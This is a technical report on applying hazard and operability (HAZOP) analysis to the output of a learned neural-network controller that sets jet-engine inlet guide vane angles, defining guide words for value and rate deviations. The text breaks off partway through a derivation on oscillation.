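# HAZOP analysis of a learned controller's output, using guide words for value and rate

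## What is a HAZOP study, and what is a learned controller?

A hazard and operability (HAZOP) study is a structured review in which a team looks for ways a design could go wrong. The team divides the system into parts, states what each part should do, and then works through a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". They combine each word with something measurable, like flow or temperature, to identify a possible departure from the intended behaviour. They then ask what could cause that departure, what harm would follow and whether the design already guards against it. Chemical engineers devised the method in the 1960s for chemical plants, and others have since applied it to train protection, software and robots.

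A controller reads measurements from a machine and sends commands back to it. Traditionally, an engineer worked out the rule for turning measurements into commands. A learned controller gets its rule from data or from trial and error. It is often a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose coefficients a training program has tuned. A HAZOP study of such a controller examines how its output can go wrong. The output's value at any moment may be too large or too small, and its rate of change may be too fast, too slow or in the wrong direction. The running example is a neural network that sets the angle of the inlet guide vanes, the adjustable blades that direct air into a jet engine's compressor.

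### How a study runs

The current international guide to the method is IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). Its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is a standards body for electrical and electronic engineering.

An experienced leader runs a HAZOP study as a series of meetings, and a recorder writes down the team's conclusions. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, a doctoral thesis from the University of York, says the usual team for a new chemical plant has about six people. The design engineers explain the design. Commissioning engineers know what tends to go wrong when a plant first starts up, and operators and maintenance staff ask how shutdowns and repairs will affect it. At least one member should know such plants well but have had little involvement in this one, since that person's main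 job is to suggest deviations.

*HAZOP*, a guidance page on the UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS Online, shows the steps with a small example in which a tanker pumps fuel oil to a ship through a hose. The team picks a section of the system to study, which practitioners call a node and IEC calls a part. In this example, the node is the line from the tanker to the ship's tank, with its pump, filter and hand valves. A node can be large in a simple system, but IEC expects smaller ones where the system is complex or the risk is high.

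Next the team writes down the design intent, which IEC defines as the "designer's desired, or specified range of behaviour". For the fuel line, the intent is to move fuel from tanker to ship with the installed pump, at 500 litres a minute and no more than 3 bar at the pump outlet. The team defines every later deviation relative to this statement, so a mistake in it spoils the rest of the study. The leader should make sure it is right before the team goes on.

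The parameters are the quantities in which the intent can fail, such as flow, pressure and temperature. According to IEC, choosing them is partly a matter of judgement. The team combines each guide word with each parameter, so "no" and "flow" give the deviation "no flow". The pairings form a grid, and some cells stay empty because the combination makes no sense, such as "reverse temperature". The leader usually selects the sensible combinations before the meeting.

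For each deviation the team looks backwards for causes and forwards for consequences. It notes the safeguards already in the design and, where they look too weak, recommends an action. In the fuel case "no flow" has three possible causes, each with its own row in the worksheet. This is one of them:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Hand valve on the pump inlet closed | No fuel reaches the ship. The pump runs dry, which could damage it and leak oil into the sea, with a fire if something ignites the leak | Operators' knowledge and training; a local stop button, for use if the pump leaks or becomes noisy | Fit a cut-out that stops the pump on low level or dry running |

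A closed valve on the other side of the pump also stops the flow, but there the pump works against a dead end and may overheat, so the team asked for a checklist of valve positions. The team added no new action for a blocked filter because the fuel arrives clean. The worksheet lists a burst hose under "more flow" because the fuel runs faster when it escapes through the hole. Guide words prompt ideas, but the team has to decide what each one means for the system it is studying.

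Different causes can share a remedy. Pumfrey reproduces part of an example by Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser in the chemical industry, in which a line feeds hydrocarbon through a settling tank to a reactor. An empty storage tank and a failed pump both cause "no flow". Either one stops the supply to the reactor and lets polymer form in a heat exchanger. A single low-level alarm on the settling tank covers both causes.

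Some teams used to record only hazardous deviations. Pumfrey reports that most now record every deviation they discuss, with a reason wherever they judge the design acceptable, so that a later reader can follow the argument. The recommendations go to the people responsible for the design. Working out remedies in detail is not a primary aim of the meetings.

A HAZOP study has no calculation at its core, and its results depend heavily on who takes part. Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, warn that the formal structure can make practitioners wrongly believe the analysis is comprehensive. Teams using the method also tend to consider failures one at a time. For combinations of events, ASEMS Online points to other techniques such as fault trees, which are diagrams of how several failures together produce an accident.

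### From pipes to signals

The method came from the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). According to ASEMS Online, in the early 1960s ICI compared how its branches reviewed new plants and concluded that the quality of the reviews depended too much on who was on each team. It asked its in-house specialists in method study to devise a formal procedure. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP*, Lawley published the first paper in 1974, and application guides followed in 1976 and 1977.

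Also in 1974, an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people, and the chemical industry then widely adopted HAZOP. Mocellin and colleagues trace the disaster to a modification. After a vessel cracked, the plant ran on a bypass pipe, which leaked before anyone had fully assessed the altered system. The international standard followed in 2001, and the current edition was published in 2016. The standard calls for regular reviews of existing studies in case the design intent or the hazards have changed.

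HAZOP was hard to apply to computers at first because programs have no pipes to examine, and Pumfrey surveys the early attempts. One proposal was to run three studies in sequence: an ordinary study of the plant, a study of the signals and actions in its control computer using the guide words "no", "more", "less" and "wrong", and a study of the human operators. The firm Cambridge Consultants used data flow diagrams in place of a chemical engineer's piping drawings. Much of this work is now called CHAZOP, for computer hazard and operability study. *Advanced Aspects of HAZOP Study*, a chapter of Frank Crawley and Brian Tyler's guide to the method, uses the term for a full examination of a computer system, as distinct from an "enhanced" study of a plant that a computer controls.

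Britain's armed forces had their own HAZOP standard, Defence Standard 00-58. Its first part, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Hazop Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics* (1996), set out requirements. A second part with the same title (2000) gave guidance, with worked examples on helicopter diagnostics and a collision avoidance system. Neither part is current. The IEC guide partly overlaps with the standard. It lists "individual signals and equipment items in a control system" among the parts that a team may study, which includes a controller's output. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applies the method to robots, including one that helps patients to stand up and walk. By his figures, a single task with nine conditions and six guide words yields 54 possible deviations to examine.

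### The control loop

A controller's output is part of a feedback loop. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, divides the equipment in the loop into sensors, logic and actuators, and signals pass through them in that order. Sensors measure the state of the machine. The controller, which is the logic, turns the measurements into a command. An actuator, such as a hydraulic ram, moves something in response. This changes the state of the machine, which the sensors measure again.

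A ram's actual position can differ from the commanded one, because the ram takes time to travel and may stick. Manufacturers therefore also measure the position. On the industrial gas turbine described in GE's *Variable Inlet Guide Vanes, with EFS*, the two hydraulic actuators that move the vanes have displacement sensors.

The command also has a rate. A digital controller works in steps, so the rate is the difference between two successive commands divided by the time between them. If the commanded angle rises by half a degree every 20 milliseconds, the commanded rate is 25 degrees per second. Each angle may be acceptable even when the rate is more than the actuator can follow.

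What separates a designed controller from a learned one is where the rule comes from. Write the rule as $u = f(x, w)$, where $x$ stands for the measurements, $u$ for the command and $w$ for the adjustable numbers inside the rule. In a designed controller an engineer chooses both $f$ and $w$. For guide vanes the result is often a schedule, a table or curve that gives an angle for each compressor speed and inlet temperature, and another engineer can draw it on paper and check it by eye. In a learned controller the engineer chooses only the general form of $f$, say a neural network of a certain size, and a training program finds $w$. Given recorded examples, the program may look for the $w$ that minimises

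$$\sum_i \left(f(x_i, w) - u_i\right)^2,$$

the total squared error between the network's commands and the desired ones, $u_i$. Under trial and error it keeps the changes to $w$ that improve some score, such as thrust in a simulated engine. For measurements that fall between the examples nobody has specified a command. The controller sends whatever the fitted function gives.

A learned controller may finish training before it enters service, or it may keep learning in service. If training has finished, the network is frozen, and the same measurements always produce the same command, provided that the network keeps no memory of earlier inputs. If learning continues, the same measurements can produce a different command next month. *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, the paper by Kurd, Kelly and colleagues from York and Oxford that supplies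 the running example, describes both kinds. In the earlier work it discusses, a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds and selects candidate solutions, tuned engine schedules only at the design stage. The paper's own Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network keeps adapting after deployment, within limits that engineers derive beforehand. Continued learning is attractive because engines wear and conditions change, but the function in the engine may no longer be the one that a safety team examined.

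### The example engine

Kurd and colleagues use a twin-spool jet engine as their example. It has two compressors on separate shafts, a low-pressure compressor that raises the pressure of the incoming air and a high-pressure compressor that raises it further. Fuel burns in the compressed air, the hot gas turns the turbines that drive the compressors, and its remaining energy produces thrust at the exhaust nozzle. Their simulation models a Rolls-Royce engine with separate controllers for fuel flow, guide vanes and nozzle area. More fuel means more thrust and higher temperatures. The guide vanes match the airflow from the fan to the high-pressure compressor.

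The matching is necessary because a compressor blade, like a small wing, stalls when the air meets it at too steep an angle and the flow breaks away from its surface. At low engine speed, the front stages get too little air for the speed of their blades, so the angle steepens. Wallner and Lubick, in *Steady-State and Surge Characteristics of a Compressor*, saw this effect in a turbojet at a test facility of NACA, the forerunner of NASA. With the vanes open, the blade tips of the early stages stalled at low speed. At medium speed there was one zone of rotating stall, a patch of stalled flow that travels around the compressor, and at high speed there was no stall. Partly closing the vanes turns the incoming air towards the direction of the blades' motion, which makes the angle shallower again.

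So the vanes should be closed at low speed and open at high speed. A US Army training text gives figures for a different engine. According to its page *Internal Cooling And Pressurization System*, the vanes are closed at low speed, at about 45.5 degrees. According to its page *Hot-Air Anti-icing System*, they begin to open above 65 per cent speed, reach 7 degrees off the centreline at 98 per cent, and cross it to −4.5 degrees at 100 per cent. These numbers fall as the vanes open, which would make "more" and "less" confusing, so this report reverses the signs. The vanes then run from −45.5 degrees when closed, through −7, to +4.5 when fully open, and a positive rate means that they are opening.

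The schedule also implies what rates of movement to expect. At any steady speed between 65 and 98 per cent, the vanes hold a constant position, so any movement needs an explanation. While the engine accelerates, the right amount of movement depends on its current speed. The vanes open by a little over one degree for each percentage point of speed up to 98 per cent, and by almost six over the last two points.

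Stall can grow into surge, a violent breakdown of the airflow through the compressor. A compressor drives air from low pressure to high, and CCJ's *Gas-Turbine Compressors* compares this to brushing water up a sloping channel, where the water runs back down if the slope is too steep. Surge can cause a loss of thrust or destroy the engine, and Kurd and colleagues consider it a particular concern when the demand for thrust is high. The surge line marks the points where surge begins across the range of engine speeds. Engineers set a working line some distance from it as the limit of allowable operation.

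Surge margin measures how much room is left. A common definition uses the pressure ratio, which is the compressor's outlet pressure divided by its inlet pressure, and compares its value at the surge line with its actual value at the same airflow:

$$\text{surge margin} = \frac{PR_{\text{surge}} - PR_{\text{actual}}}{PR_{\text{actual}}} \times 100\%.$$

On this definition, a compressor running at a ratio of 10 that would surge at 10.66 has a margin of 6.6 per cent. Kurd and colleagues give this margin as the objective for each of the two compressors in normal operation. For an aircraft that needs all its thrust to avoid a collision, they lower both objectives to 1 per cent.

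Maximum fuel flow reduces the surge margin, and so do vanes that are too far open at low speed. Vanes that are too far closed at high speed restrict the air the engine needs for thrust. On GE's industrial turbine, the vanes close during large power reductions to cut the airflow quickly and maintain the margin against stall, so vanes that reached the right angle too late would not give this protection. The design intent for the vane command in the running example is therefore to follow the schedule for the present speed and inlet temperature, opening the vanes as the engine speeds up and closing them as it slows. The command must change at a rate the actuator can match and leave enough surge margin throughout.

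## Why analyse the controller's output instead of its inner workings?

A HAZOP team could apply its guide words to almost any part of a learned controller, from the training data to the individual weights (the adjustable numbers $w$) or the output command. The argument for choosing the command is that a HAZOP study needs a design intent, which a single weight lacks, and that the controller can affect the engine only through its output. A team can therefore list the harmful things the controller might do by listing the ways its output can go wrong, without first understanding the network. Each step of this argument is roughly right but has exceptions.

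### Testing the argument

Take a small network that computes the vane angle $u$ from the compressor speed $x$:

$$u = \sum_j v_j \tanh(a_j x + b_j).$$

Each $j$ is one unit of the network, with three weights $a_j$, $b_j$ and $v_j$, and tanh is a smooth S-shaped function. No engineer chose the value of $a_3$, and it has no single right value, because swapping all three weights of unit 3 with those of unit 7 leaves every command unchanged. So "more $a_3$" doesn't describe a deviation from any intended value. In a designed schedule, by contrast, somebody chose the angle for 80 per cent speed for a reason.

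Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), object to ordinary networks because they scatter their function across the weights in a way that people cannot follow, which hinders hazard analysis. *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) does include a faulty weight in its list of possible faults, but it defines a weight as faulty if its contribution to the final output makes the network's function hazardous. An analyst would therefore have to look at the output to tell whether a weight is faulty.

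Larger parts of a network can have an intent, even though single weights do not. In what Kurd, Kelly and Austin call a hybrid network, engineers write rules, build them into the network's structure and extract them again after training. A rule such as "if speed is low, close the vanes" has an obvious purpose, and a team can ask what would happen if training removed or inverted its condition. The adaptive network in the running example is a hybrid network. Training data has an intent too, since each recorded angle should match the vanes' actual angle. The lack of intent is therefore a good reason not to study single weights, but it does not justify ignoring the rules or the training data.

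The claim that a controller acts only through its output is physically sound, because its internal values can't move air directly, but the team has to include every output in the analysis. In the self-managing engine control that Kurd and colleagues propose, each controller also reports its health and faults to a higher layer of software, which uses the reports when it adapts the controllers. A false report could do harm even when the vane command is correct. A network that adds units as it learns could also do harm by filling the memory and stopping other programs on the same processor.

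Signals can also go wrong on either side of the controller. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026), which covers the control of a dam's spillway gates, treats guide words as equally applicable to sensor readings, control signals and actuator responses. A study of the command alone would miss a ram that sticks after receiving the right command, so the worksheet needs separate rows for the achieved position.

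An analyst can list the deviations without understanding the network. The vane command is one number that changes over time, and the ways its value and rate can go wrong follow from that alone. They would be the same if the command came from a printed schedule. Kurd and colleagues likewise treat omission (no output when there should be one) and commission (an output when there should be none) as failure modes of any function a controller might have.

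Recognising a deviation is harder than naming it, because the team needs to know the right angle for each condition. Suppose the vanes open in a straight line from −45.5 degrees at 65 per cent speed to −7 degrees at 98 per cent. A command of −28 degrees is then correct at 80 per cent. At 65 per cent the same command is 17.5 degrees too far open and reduces the surge margin, while at 98 per cent it is 21 degrees too far closed and reduces thrust. If the team divides speed and inlet temperature into ten bands each, there are 100 combinations. Six measurements divided the same way would give a million. Kurd and colleagues report that safety engineers cannot practically work out bounds on the correct output for controllers with several inputs. They add that nobody can judge one adaptive controller independently of the others, because the engine responds to vanes, fuel and nozzle together.

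Analysts cannot list departures from the intended output if nobody can say what that output should be. This is a problem for the approach because people often choose a neural network when they cannot write a full specification, and Kurd, Kelly and Austin describe the requirements for networks as intentionally incomplete. They suggest that engineers may still be able to say which outputs are safe without knowing which is best, and may certify a network that performs only part of the desired function, provided that it performs that part safely. This works fairly well for guide vanes, where the schedule and the surge line exist independently of the network, but much less well for a network that interprets photographs.

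### Kurd and Kelly's four criteria

When Kurd and Kelly wrote, industry mostly restricted neural networks to advisory roles in safety-critical work, because nobody had produced a convincing safety case for giving them more. A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They proposed four things that a safety case for a network should establish:

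- **Mapping.** The network turns inputs into outputs correctly. The 2007 paper changes "correctly" to "safely".
- **Repeatability.** The network's observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable. If it keeps learning, an output that was valid before must not become flawed.
- **Faulty inputs.** The network tolerates them, either by detecting and suppressing them or by staying in a safe state. Kurd and Kelly make this one optional, since some applications can guarantee good inputs.
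- **Hazardous outputs.** The network does not produce any, whatever the state of its inputs. An output is hazardous if it lies outside a specified set or target function.

All four concern inputs and outputs. Kurd and Kelly define observable behaviour as the mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of the weights that produce it.

Kurd, Kelly and Austin then name the failure modes that the criteria should rule out. Most of them correspond to a deviation in the value or rate of the vane command:

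| Failure mode | Example in the vane controller | Matching deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Output missing | No new angle reaches the actuator | "No" value |
| Output outside a safe region | The vanes are too far open at 65 per cent speed | "More" or "less" value |
| Output discontinuous over a series of inputs | The angle jumps 10 degrees in one 20-millisecond step, a rate of 500 degrees per second | "More" rate, or oscillation if the jumps go back and forth |
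| Output hazardous where it was safe before further learning | The angle at 80 per cent speed was right last month and is wrong now | Any value or rate deviation, with learning as the cause |
| Response slower than the limit | The right angle arrives after the engine's speed has changed | Partial: the command is late, so its value lags behind the schedule |
| Memory overflow | The vane command may look normal until the program stops | None |
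| Training examples not learned in the time available | Nothing shows until the engine meets those conditions | None |

Guide words do not fit the failure after further learning well. A guide word describes the output at one moment or over a few steps, whereas this failure is a difference between two versions of the controller. A team can find the wrong angle with "more" or "less", but it will not think of learning as the cause unless someone asks. No guide word matches a memory overflow until the overflow interrupts the command, so the team has to study the computer as a separate part to find it beforehand.

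Combining the guide word "no" with "rate of change" also leads a team directly to a frozen command, a failure that the list covers only in general terms. Suppose the command freezes at +4.5 degrees, fully open, while the engine slows from full speed to 65 per cent. The output is present, continuous and within the vanes' range of travel. It would breach a safe region only if engineers had made the region depend on speed. Otherwise, the failure falls under a catch-all entry in the 2007 paper for an undesired output in response to a valid input.

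Kurd and Kelly's criteria concern outputs, but they do not think that studying outputs is enough. They accept output monitors or bounds as a way to prevent hazardous outputs. To show that the mapping is correct, they want analysis of the network's internal structure, and they consider it insufficient to infer the function from its responses to sample inputs. One of their complaints is that test sets give an overall error without explaining individual outputs. The short argument for studying the command therefore has a gap. A team can list dangerous outputs without understanding the network, but to show that the network will never produce them, it needs either that understanding or something outside the network that blocks them.

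### The case for looking inside

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, argue for applying the guide words to the model's inner workings as well. Their method, HILLS, uses a HAZOP study at three levels: the whole system, the machine learning life cycle (collecting and labelling data, training the network and installing it), and the inside of the trained model.

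Their example is an underwater vehicle that must find and enter a dock. A camera sends pictures to YOLO, a neural network that detects and locates objects, and the vehicle plans its path from the result. The researchers divide this into 11 nodes: three at the system level, six in the life cycle and two inside the model.

The system-level analysis is close to an ordinary HAZOP study. On the link from camera to network, "no action" leads to an erratic trajectory, because the current pushes a passive vehicle around. One cause is missing sensor data, and one remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound. The team can also identify misclassification as a cause of crashes at this level. But some of the remedies depend on how the network was built and trained, and the system level has no nodes for that.

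Qi and colleagues redefine existing guide words for the life cycle. "More" and "less", which might refer to an additive in a chemical plant, here refer to amounts of data. "Part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. They also add five words for the life cycle and the model: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). For example, a "wrong label" on a training picture lowers the network's accuracy. As remedies, they propose checking the labels and setting a minimum reliability for recognising critical objects.

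HILLS calls low accuracy of this kind a latent hazard. It arises at a level that involves no hardware, so it cannot cause an accident directly. This definition fits the claim that harm passes through the output. A mislabelled picture hurts nobody until the network misreads a dock and the vehicle steers accordingly. HILLS is best understood as an objection to analysing only the output.

The same questions would be useful for the guide vanes. Suppose the network opens them 10 degrees too far at 70 per cent speed. An output-level worksheet would list "more value", the lost surge margin and, as the cause, something like "network error". A life-cycle study might find that the position sensor on the test engine read 10 degrees off, making every recorded angle a wrong label, or that there were very few recordings near that speed. The team would need to correct the records in the first case and collect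 more in the second. If the fuel and nozzle controllers learned from the same engine, the team should also check them for related errors, which three separate output tables would not prompt it to do.

The analysis is less convincing at the innermost level. In a model of up to five layers, each layer is a node. In a larger model, the team groups layers into blocks such as "feature extracting". The deviations are phrases like "wrong extracting", and the consequence is often just "wrong outputs", with no indication of which outputs or how wrong. Some remedies are general advice, such as choosing a suitable learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights). Qi and colleagues assume that remedies are easier at the higher levels, and they allow a team to stop before the innermost level if it has already found and mitigated all the hazards.

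They also acknowledge other limits. They link the levels by matching guide words, which fails when two experts choose different words for the same problem. The probabilities in their diagram of causes are only illustrative. They demonstrate the method on one vehicle, and no second team ran an ordinary HAZOP study for comparison.

Their example also favours looking inside the network because, unlike the guide-vane controller, it interprets pictures and issues no commands. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a related simulation in which other software plans the path and a conventional feedback controller then drives the thrusters. "More" and "less" mean little when the output is the label "dock", but a vane angle has a size, a sign and a rate, so guide words are much more useful for analysing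 it.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a control problem, automatic emergency braking. It extended a different hazard analysis method, STPA, to the development and internal layers of a learned braking controller. An analyst could already see from the ordinary control loop that the network might fail to send the correct braking signal. The extension added possible reasons, such as a training score that left out a secondary goal. The researchers rated their extended analysis as more comprehensive, but also as more difficult and higher in time and cost. These are their own qualitative ratings, but the pattern is plausible because the dangerous output was already visible from outside and the extra work went into explaining it.

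### How often, and why

A table of output deviations contains no frequencies, but engineers can estimate some of them without opening the network. Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell they estimate how likely an input is to fall there, $p_i$, and how likely the network is to err there, $\lambda_i$. The overall chance of an error is then

$$\lambda = \sum_i p_i \lambda_i.$$

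In an artificial example with 62,500 cells, the average error rate per cell was 0.30 per cent. When each cell was weighted by how often inputs fell in it, the rate was 0.49 per cent, because the network's mistakes were concentrated in the most frequently used cells. For guide vanes, each cell could be a combination of speed and inlet temperature, and any angle outside the safe range could count as an error. With many measurements the number of cells becomes very large, so Dong and colleagues use a sample of cells for images.

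The reason for an error is harder to find from the controller's output alone. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) presents a simulated treatment problem, built from hospital records, for testing learning programs. One treatment is a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Its dose should change gradually because abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. A program that chooses each dose only from the patient's current state may still make many sudden changes.

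In HAZOP terms this is "more rate of change", and a team could find it without knowing anything about the program. No component has failed, and every dose may look reasonable for the state in which the program chose it. The cause is in the problem's setup, which doesn't make the program take the previous dose into account. A search through the network's layers might well miss this cause too, whereas the HILLS guide word "part of", in the sense of an incomplete definition, points towards it.

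A vane network that reads only the current speed and temperature has the same weakness. Between 98 and 100 per cent speed, the correct angle changes by almost six degrees per percentage point. If the speed reading flickers by a tenth of a point from one 20-millisecond step to the next, the command moves by about 0.6 degrees, a rate of nearly 29 degrees per second. An engineer who knows only that the command is jumping might retrain the network on more examples of the same schedule, but the jumps would remain because the network already follows the schedule exactly.

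## What does each guide word mean for a value and for a rate of change?

A flicker in the speed reading can move the vane command at nearly 29 degrees per second while the engine speed is almost steady. To call that "more rate of change", a team must first specify how fast the vanes should be moving and how large a deviation it will accept. The standard definitions are too general to provide these limits. IEC lists "more" as a quantitative increase, "no" as a complete negation of the design intent, and "reverse" as the logical opposite of that intent. Guiochet notes that no systematic method exists for adapting guide words to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever adapts them. A controller's command is easier than most cases because a team can write nearly every deviation of a single number as an inequality.

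### The intended command and the tolerance

Let $u(t)$ be the command at time $t$ and $u^*(t)$ the intended command, both in degrees. Let $r(t)$ and $r^*(t)$ be their rates of change, in degrees per second. For the guide vanes, the schedule sets $u^*$. On the straight-line schedule used earlier, $u^*$ rises by about 1.17 degrees for each percentage point of speed up to 98 per cent, so an engine that gains 6 percentage points per second in that range has an intended rate $r^*$ of 7 degrees per second.

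No controller matches $u^*$ exactly, so each definition needs a tolerance. In Kurd and Kelly's definition of a hazardous output, $u^*$ would be the target function, and the tolerance widens it into a set of commands. A command outside the set is a deviation, but the team must still determine whether it is a hazard.

The vane example needs three tolerances. The figures are illustrative, since real limits depend on the engine and its actuator.

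- $\varepsilon$ = 5 degrees is the largest acceptable error in the command.
- $R$ = 30 degrees per second is the fastest acceptable rate.
- $\delta$ = 2 degrees per second is the largest acceptable shortfall in the rate. A command that moves no faster than this counts as standing still.

The tolerance is much wider above the intended rate than below it. A command that has fallen 3 degrees behind has to move faster than $r^*$ briefly to catch up, and a team would not want to record every such correction. A command that has run ahead has to slow down, which looks like a shortfall, but the team can ignore it if it lasts only a few steps.

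The intended command must also respect the upper rate limit. Between 98 and 100 per cent speed, the schedule rises by 5.75 degrees per percentage point, so an engine still gaining 6 points per second would need 34.5 degrees per second. A controller that kept to the limit of 30 degrees per second would then seem too slow. The team should apply the rate limit to the schedule and use the result as $u^*$.

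### Deviations in value

| Guide word | Definition | Example for the vanes |
|---|---|---|
| More | $u > u^* + \varepsilon$ | −30 degrees at 71 per cent speed, where −38.5 is right: 8.5 too far open |
| Less | $u < u^* - \varepsilon$ | −20 degrees at 95 per cent speed, where −10.5 is right: 9.5 too far closed |
| No (missing signal) | No valid new command arrives when one is due | The controller's program stops |
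| No (zero command) | $u = 0$ while $\lvert u^* \rvert > \varepsilon$ | 0 degrees at 65 per cent speed: 45.5 too far open |
| Reverse (wrong sign) | $u$ and $u^*$ have opposite signs and differ by more than $\varepsilon$ | −4.5 degrees at 100 per cent speed, where +4.5 is right: 9 too far closed |

"More" means further open here, regardless of the angle's absolute value. The closed position, −45.5, has a large absolute value but is the least open angle the vanes can take. Zero only marks the centreline.

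This is also why a command of zero differs from a missing command. For a fuel valve, zero might mean "off". For the vanes it means almost fully open, which is nearly right at full speed and badly wrong at low speed. A missing command has no value, so what the vanes do depends on how the actuator responds when no command arrives. Pumfrey describes two common ways for programs to pass data. In a "pool", the sender overwrites a stored number and the receiver reads whatever is there, so if the sender stops, the receiver keeps using the old number. In a "channel", the receiver waits for new data and can't proceed without it. Other designs may substitute zero. A missing command can therefore become a frozen command, a halted actuator program or a command to open the vanes, and the analyst has to record which in the worksheet row.

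An entry for "no action" should also say how long the deviation lasts. Qi and colleagues list both transient and permanent loss of sensor data under "no action" for their underwater vehicle, but they link only the permanent loss to running short of power.

A sign error also has different effects at different speeds. At 100 per cent speed it leaves the vanes 9 degrees too far closed, as in the table. At 98 per cent it turns −7 into +7, which is past the end of the vanes' travel, so they stop at +4.5, 11.5 degrees too far open. At 65 per cent it produces +45.5, an impossible angle that a simple range check would reject. Any command the controller issues is above, below or inside the tolerance band, so "more" and "less" already cover these cases. "Reverse" is still worth keeping, because a team that saw only the separate results might not realise they share a cause.

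The remaining IEC words add little for a single number. "As well as" and "part of" concern qualitative additions and losses, and an angle has no parts to add or lose. "Other than" could cover the vanes receiving a command meant for the nozzle, but that command would still arrive as an angle that is too large or too small. Qi and colleagues use the general deviation "wrong value" for their data link, but it would be too coarse for the vanes, where errors towards open and towards closed do different kinds of harm.

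### Deviations in rate

With $u_k$ as the command at step $k$ and $\Delta t$ as the time between steps, the commanded rate is

$$r_k = \frac{u_k - u_{k-1}}{\Delta t}.$$

Zero has a physical meaning for a rate because it means the command has stopped changing, so the definitions measure speed in the intended direction. Let $s$ be +1 when the vanes should be opening and −1 when they should be closing, so that $sr$ is positive whenever they move the right way.

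| Guide word | Definition | Example for the vanes, intended to open at 7 degrees per second |
|---|---|---|
| More | $sr > R$, or $\lvert r \rvert > R$ if the vanes should be holding still | They open at 40 degrees per second |
| Less | $\delta < sr < \lvert r^* \rvert - \delta$ | They open at 3 degrees per second |
| No (frozen output) | $\lvert r \rvert \le \delta$ | The command stays at −31.5 degrees |
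| Reverse (wrong direction of travel) | $sr < -\delta$ | They close at 7 degrees per second |

"Less", "no" and "reverse" apply only when the intended rate is above $2\delta$, which is 4 degrees per second here. Below that, the team treats the vanes as holding still, and only "more" applies. Some teams may prefer "faster" and "slower" to "more" and "less", though the deviations are the same. Qi and colleagues include "faster" and "slower" among the common guide words.

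A command's direction of travel and its sign can be wrong independently of each other. If the command moves from −20 to −25 degrees while the engine speeds up, its sign is correct throughout, but the vanes are closing when they should open. In normal operation near full speed, the command changes from negative to positive while travelling in the right direction.

A frozen output is hard to notice because it is often correct. At a steady 80 per cent speed the command should stay at −28 degrees, so a frozen controller and a working one give the same output. They differ only when the engine changes speed. If the speed changes slowly, at 2 percentage points per second, the intended rate is about 2.3 degrees per second and none of the rate words applies. The value error still grows, and if the engine is accelerating, it counts as "less" value after about two seconds.

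### Why one kind of deviation does not imply the other

The value error at any time is the error at the start plus everything that the difference in rates has added since:

$$u(t) - u^*(t) = \left[u(0) - u^*(0)\right] + \int_0^t \left(r - r^*\right) dt'.$$

A large rate error that lasts one step adds little to the value error. A value error that was there at the start stays the same size if the rates match. These short traces use made-up numbers:

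| Situation | Intended commands (degrees) | Actual commands (degrees) | Value | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden step at 80 per cent speed, one command every 20 milliseconds | −28, −28, −28, −28 | −28, −28, −25, −25 | Acceptable: at most 3 degrees off | "More": 150 degrees per second in one step |
| Constant offset during acceleration, readings every 100 milliseconds | −31.5, −30.8, −30.1, −29.4 | −23.5, −22.8, −22.1, −21.4 | "More": 8 degrees too far open | Correct: 7 degrees per second |
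| Frozen command during acceleration, readings every 100 milliseconds | −31.5, −30.8, −30.1, −29.4 | −31.5, −31.5, −31.5, −31.5 | Acceptable so far: at most 2.1 degrees off | "No": 0 instead of 7 |

In the frozen case, the rate is wrong from the start but the value error passes 5 degrees only after 0.7 seconds, so a check on the rate could give an earlier warning. Something like the sudden step could happen in the adaptive controller that Kurd and colleagues describe. They warn that imposing new bounds on the network while the engine is running may produce a spike or a high rate of change in its output. Even if the new bounds are sensible, the jump from the old angle to the new one could do harm.

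Engineers already limit the value and the rate of other engine quantities separately. In their objectives for normal operation, Kurd and colleagues give 813°C for the turbine blade temperature and 1,320 degrees per second for its rate of change. Their engine diagram also shows a rate limit on the thrust demand, to keep the engine from accelerating too fast.

### Oscillation

Suppose that the engine is running at a steady speed and the vane command swings 2 degrees either side of the intended angle, twice a second:

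$$u(t) = u^* + 2\sin(2\pi \cdot 2t).$$

The largest error is 2 degrees, well inside the 5-degree tolerance. The rate is greatest as the command passes through the middle of its swing, where it reaches

$$2\pi \cdot 2 \cdot 2 \approx 25 \text{ degrees per second},$$

which is below the limit of 30. "Less", "no" and "reverse" don't apply, because the vanes have no intended movement to fall short of or oppose. The command therefore passes every test in both tables. Yet it travels 4 degrees from one extreme to the other, four times a second. If the actuator keeps up, it moves 16 degrees every second and ends up where it started. In an hour this adds up to 57,600 degrees, or more than 1,100 times the vanes' full range of 50 degrees.

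A tighter rate limit would not solve the problem. An oscillation with amplitude $A$ and frequency $f$ has a peak rate of $2\pi f A$ and travels $4fA$ every second. If the peak rate is exactly at the limit $R$, then $A = R/(2\pi f)$ and the distance travelled per second is

$$4f \cdot \frac{R}{2\pi f} = \frac{2R}{\pi}.$$

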